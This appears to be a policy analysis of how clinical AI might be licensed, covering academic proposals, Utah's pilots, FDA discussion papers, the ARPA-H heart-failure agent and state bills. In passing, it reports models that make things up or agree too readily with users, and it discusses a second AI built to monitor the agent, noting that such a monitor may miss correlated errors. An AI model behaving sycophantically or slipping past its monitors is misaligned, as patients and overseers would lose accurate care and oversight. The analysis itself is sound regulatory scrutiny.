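Bressman, Shachar and Stern proposed licensing clinical AI in a similar way in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed their own version in *JAMA* in April 2026. Utah's AI office included a third version among four long-term ideas it asked the medical board to help evaluate, according to the state's slides. The other three were having AI work under a doctor's oversight, requiring structured trials, and monitoring models throughout their use. The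 table draws on those slides and on Penn LDI's summaries of the two academic proposals.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treating patients | National exams on defined skills | At least the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams | Training that the FDA evaluates |
| Supervised practice | A pilot in accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases | A "digital residency" that the state monitors |
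| Scope of the licence | Listed functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting | Not specified |
| Afterwards | Yearly retesting and a public record of disciplinary action | Renewal every one or two years | Continuing enforcement by the state's licensing division |
| Who is in charge | Ideally a new federal board, working with the FDA and state boards | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | The FDA and the state |

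Both academic proposals would grant much less authority than a doctor's licence. An American medical licence legally covers the whole of medicine, and hospitals then decide which procedures each doctor may perform. An AI's licence would list its permitted tasks from the start. In Bergman's example, an AI in a rural clinic might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but it couldn't prescribe without a clinician. Utah has already agreed to give Doctronic more authority to prescribe than that.

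The proposals differ on whether to rely on the exams that human doctors take. Bergman's group would, but Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, wrote that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". He argued that models can do well on exam questions and still make things up, agree too readily with users or behave unpredictably in practice.

Bressman compared Utah's approach with American medicine before national standards. In 1910, the Flexner Report showed how much medical schools varied in quality, and it led to common requirements for training. Bressman wants similar requirements for AI, so that companies don't choose their own tests and then persuade each state to accept them.

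The scope of the licence is also in question. Bressman and colleagues propose licensing a developer's base model, according to CHLPI, Harvard's centre for health law and policy. Bergman told Penn LDI that the clinical risk lies in how a clinic uses a model. He cited sepsis software from the health-records company Epic, which performed worse in practice than the company's reports had suggested. In 2021, an outside study at the University of Michigan found that the software missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. To address this risk, Bressman's group would have each hospital test the AI locally and decide what it may do there.

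Supervised practice could produce strong evidence, because software can handle far more cases than a trainee doctor. If a doctor spent three minutes on each case, reviewing 100,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the doctor found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the overall rate of serious errors below 3 in 100,000. But if those cases were split equally among 100 kinds of decision, there would be only 1,000 of each, and the rate for any one kind could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that a doctor can spot every serious error in three minutes.

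### Can an exam show that software is competent?

Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. A medical student who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly read the label on a bottle, so examiners don't test label reading.

Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in AI. AI has reached gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, an international programming contest for university students, yet models from several companies got the question about coffee mugs wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the categories people found harder tended to be easier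 for the models.

Examiners also assume that a student who answers one question correctly could answer similar ones. Among the 12 best models, failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three. In one group of variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models almost always answered the other three correctly. An exam with only one of those three would not have revealed that failure.

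In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the usual answer to a riddle even though the researchers had changed a key condition. A similar mistake could harm a patient whose case looks routine except for one unusual detail.

This is a strong objection to reusing human exams but a weaker one to testing AI for a licence. Examiners could write tests for AI that include many variants of each case, repeated tries, photographs and patients who leave out details. Unlike a student, software can answer thousands of such questions overnight.

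It is hard to know which questions predict good care. Medical boards can compare doctors' exam scores with decades of their later work, but comparable records for AI barely exist, and they could go out of date quickly as new models come out. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026, and their results appeared less than four months later. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out in between.

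### Where the FDA stands on generative AI

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses *generative AI*, which produces open-ended output such as text. An FDA advisory committee discussed such devices in November 2024 and November 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that committee members recommended sorting the devices by risk and creating a central database where users could report errors.

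On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and accepts that testing every possible input may be unreasonable. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes the alternative the agency is considering, which resembles a doctor's training. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and handling new situations. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions.

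According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a company could carry out that second stage by testing the software on past patients' data, having it talk to actors, or running it in a clinic without letting it affect anyone's care. It could also run a prospective study, as IDx did.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the FDA had raised the possibility of comparing a device with an expert panel or with a "median clinician". The choice could matter a great deal, because general ophthalmologists in EyeArt's trial found only about a fifth of the diseased eyes. Software that found 40% would have detected twice as many and still missed most of them.

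The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for software that clears patients, because clinics rarely learn about the cases it misses. It would be safer if clinicians reviewed a sample of the device's outputs, which the FDA is considering. Lenz pointed out that the FDA has accepted this trade-off in principle but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

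RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments. The comment period closed on 19 October. Earlier that month, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the FDA planned to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Final rules could take much longer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) noted that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

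Some lawyers also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products, while states license doctors.

Some products may reach patients before these questions are settled. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use without the usual authorisation. MedTech Dive reported that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Illinois bans AI from conducting therapy.

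### ADVOCATE and the heart-failure agent

The most ambitious federal project, ADVOCATE, deliberately does not seek general authority. It aims to build an AI agent for people with heart failure. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is spending up to $62.7 million on the project over four years. In September 2026, it chose Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to develop competing versions of the agent.

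A doctor would prescribe the agent to a patient. It would talk to the patient between appointments, read health records and wearable data, and change some prescriptions by itself. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, explained its narrow focus in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," he said, but it can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure.

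ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets targets for an AI agent that provides cardiovascular care. After two years, the agent must be no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy in tests with simulated patients. More than 95% of its actions must be appropriate, and its serious error rate must be below 3%.

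Those thresholds would be too lenient for unsupervised use. If each action has a 95% chance of being appropriate, an agent that takes ten actions for a patient has a 40% chance of taking at least one inappropriate action. If the 3% limit applies to each case, an agent just under it could make nearly 30 serious errors in 1,000 cases.

But the targets only determine which agents go on to larger studies. Health systems will then randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and serious side effects. That would be much better evidence of whether patients benefit than IDx-DR's trial, which measured only accuracy.

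The FDA may receive the companies' applications before it can see the most informative results. The companies must apply within 24 months of getting their contracts, but the large randomised studies are due to run from about month 25 to month 39. The FDA could wait for those results or approve the agent on condition that the studies continue.

ARPA-H also wants to end the need for clinicians to approve each output. It is paying Stanford University to build a second AI that monitors the agent and sends doubtful decisions to a clinician. Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models often failed the same question, so a second model may not catch enough errors. Stanford's design also includes rule-based checks, which could catch some of the errors the second model misses. Updoc's agent uses rules written by clinicians to check every proposed action against approved protocols. This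 resembles the run-time assurance that aviation engineers use to contain neural networks.

### Bills that would let AI prescribe

Congress could settle part of the legal question. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The AI would need state authorisation and FDA approval, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill was still in committee in April 2026, Bressman wrote. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

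The bill would remove one legal obstacle but wouldn't create a general licence by itself. The FDA and the states would decide what evidence to require.

Some state lawmakers want to go further. Perrone reported that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license medical AI, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sets out three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and provides for companies to receive a final decision within 90 days of a complete application.

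One version of the template would create a licensing board that needs a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do. On a nine-member board, four members could block a new restriction even after a pattern of errors had emerged. The two-thirds requirement would make it harder to correct a licence that turned out to be too broad.

### One broad licence or one task at a time?

Utah is widening AI's authority one pilot at a time. It has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, according to the state's slides. Approving pilots separately lets regulators ask for evidence about each task and withdraw one permission without stopping the others. This fits the existing approvals, each of which rested on evidence or safeguards for a particular use.

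Approving AI only for narrow tasks has drawbacks. In its main trial, IDx-DR advised six people with a possible sign of glaucoma to come back in a year, because the software checks for only one disease. A more general system might have detected the sign. Patients with several conditions also need someone to consider their treatments together, because ten separately approved programs might each give reasonable advice that is dangerous in combination.

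Bergman also argues that a large shortage of doctors requires AI systems that handle some cases alone, because AI that assists doctors can increase care only as far as the supply of doctors allows. For someone who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, an AI slightly less accurate than a doctor could still be an improvement. This is a good reason to run trials where care is scarce, but it doesn't show how many tasks the AI can handle safely.

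A gradual approach can also go further than anyone intended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which companies significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Scope can also grow from one pilot to the next. Utah approved a pilot for first prescriptions before announcing that Doctronic's renewal software had started working without sign-off. Each step may look modest compared with the previous one, even if nobody would have agreed to all of them at the start.

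A licensing board would have the advantage of considering an AI's whole role at once. But to justify a broad licence, it would need evidence that competence at some tasks predicts competence at others, and the results from Kelly and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does.

Regulators could test whether an AI's results on some groups of medicines predict its results on others. Suppose an AI has a good record of renewing prescriptions for ten groups. Before it starts on an eleventh, the company would have to use the earlier results to predict the AI's rate of serious errors, and independent doctors would then review enough cases to check the prediction. If the predictions held for several new groups in a row, including some that outsiders had chosen because they looked difficult, the regulator could reasonably approve the next few together. If the AI did much worse than predicted on even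 one, the regulator should keep testing each group separately.
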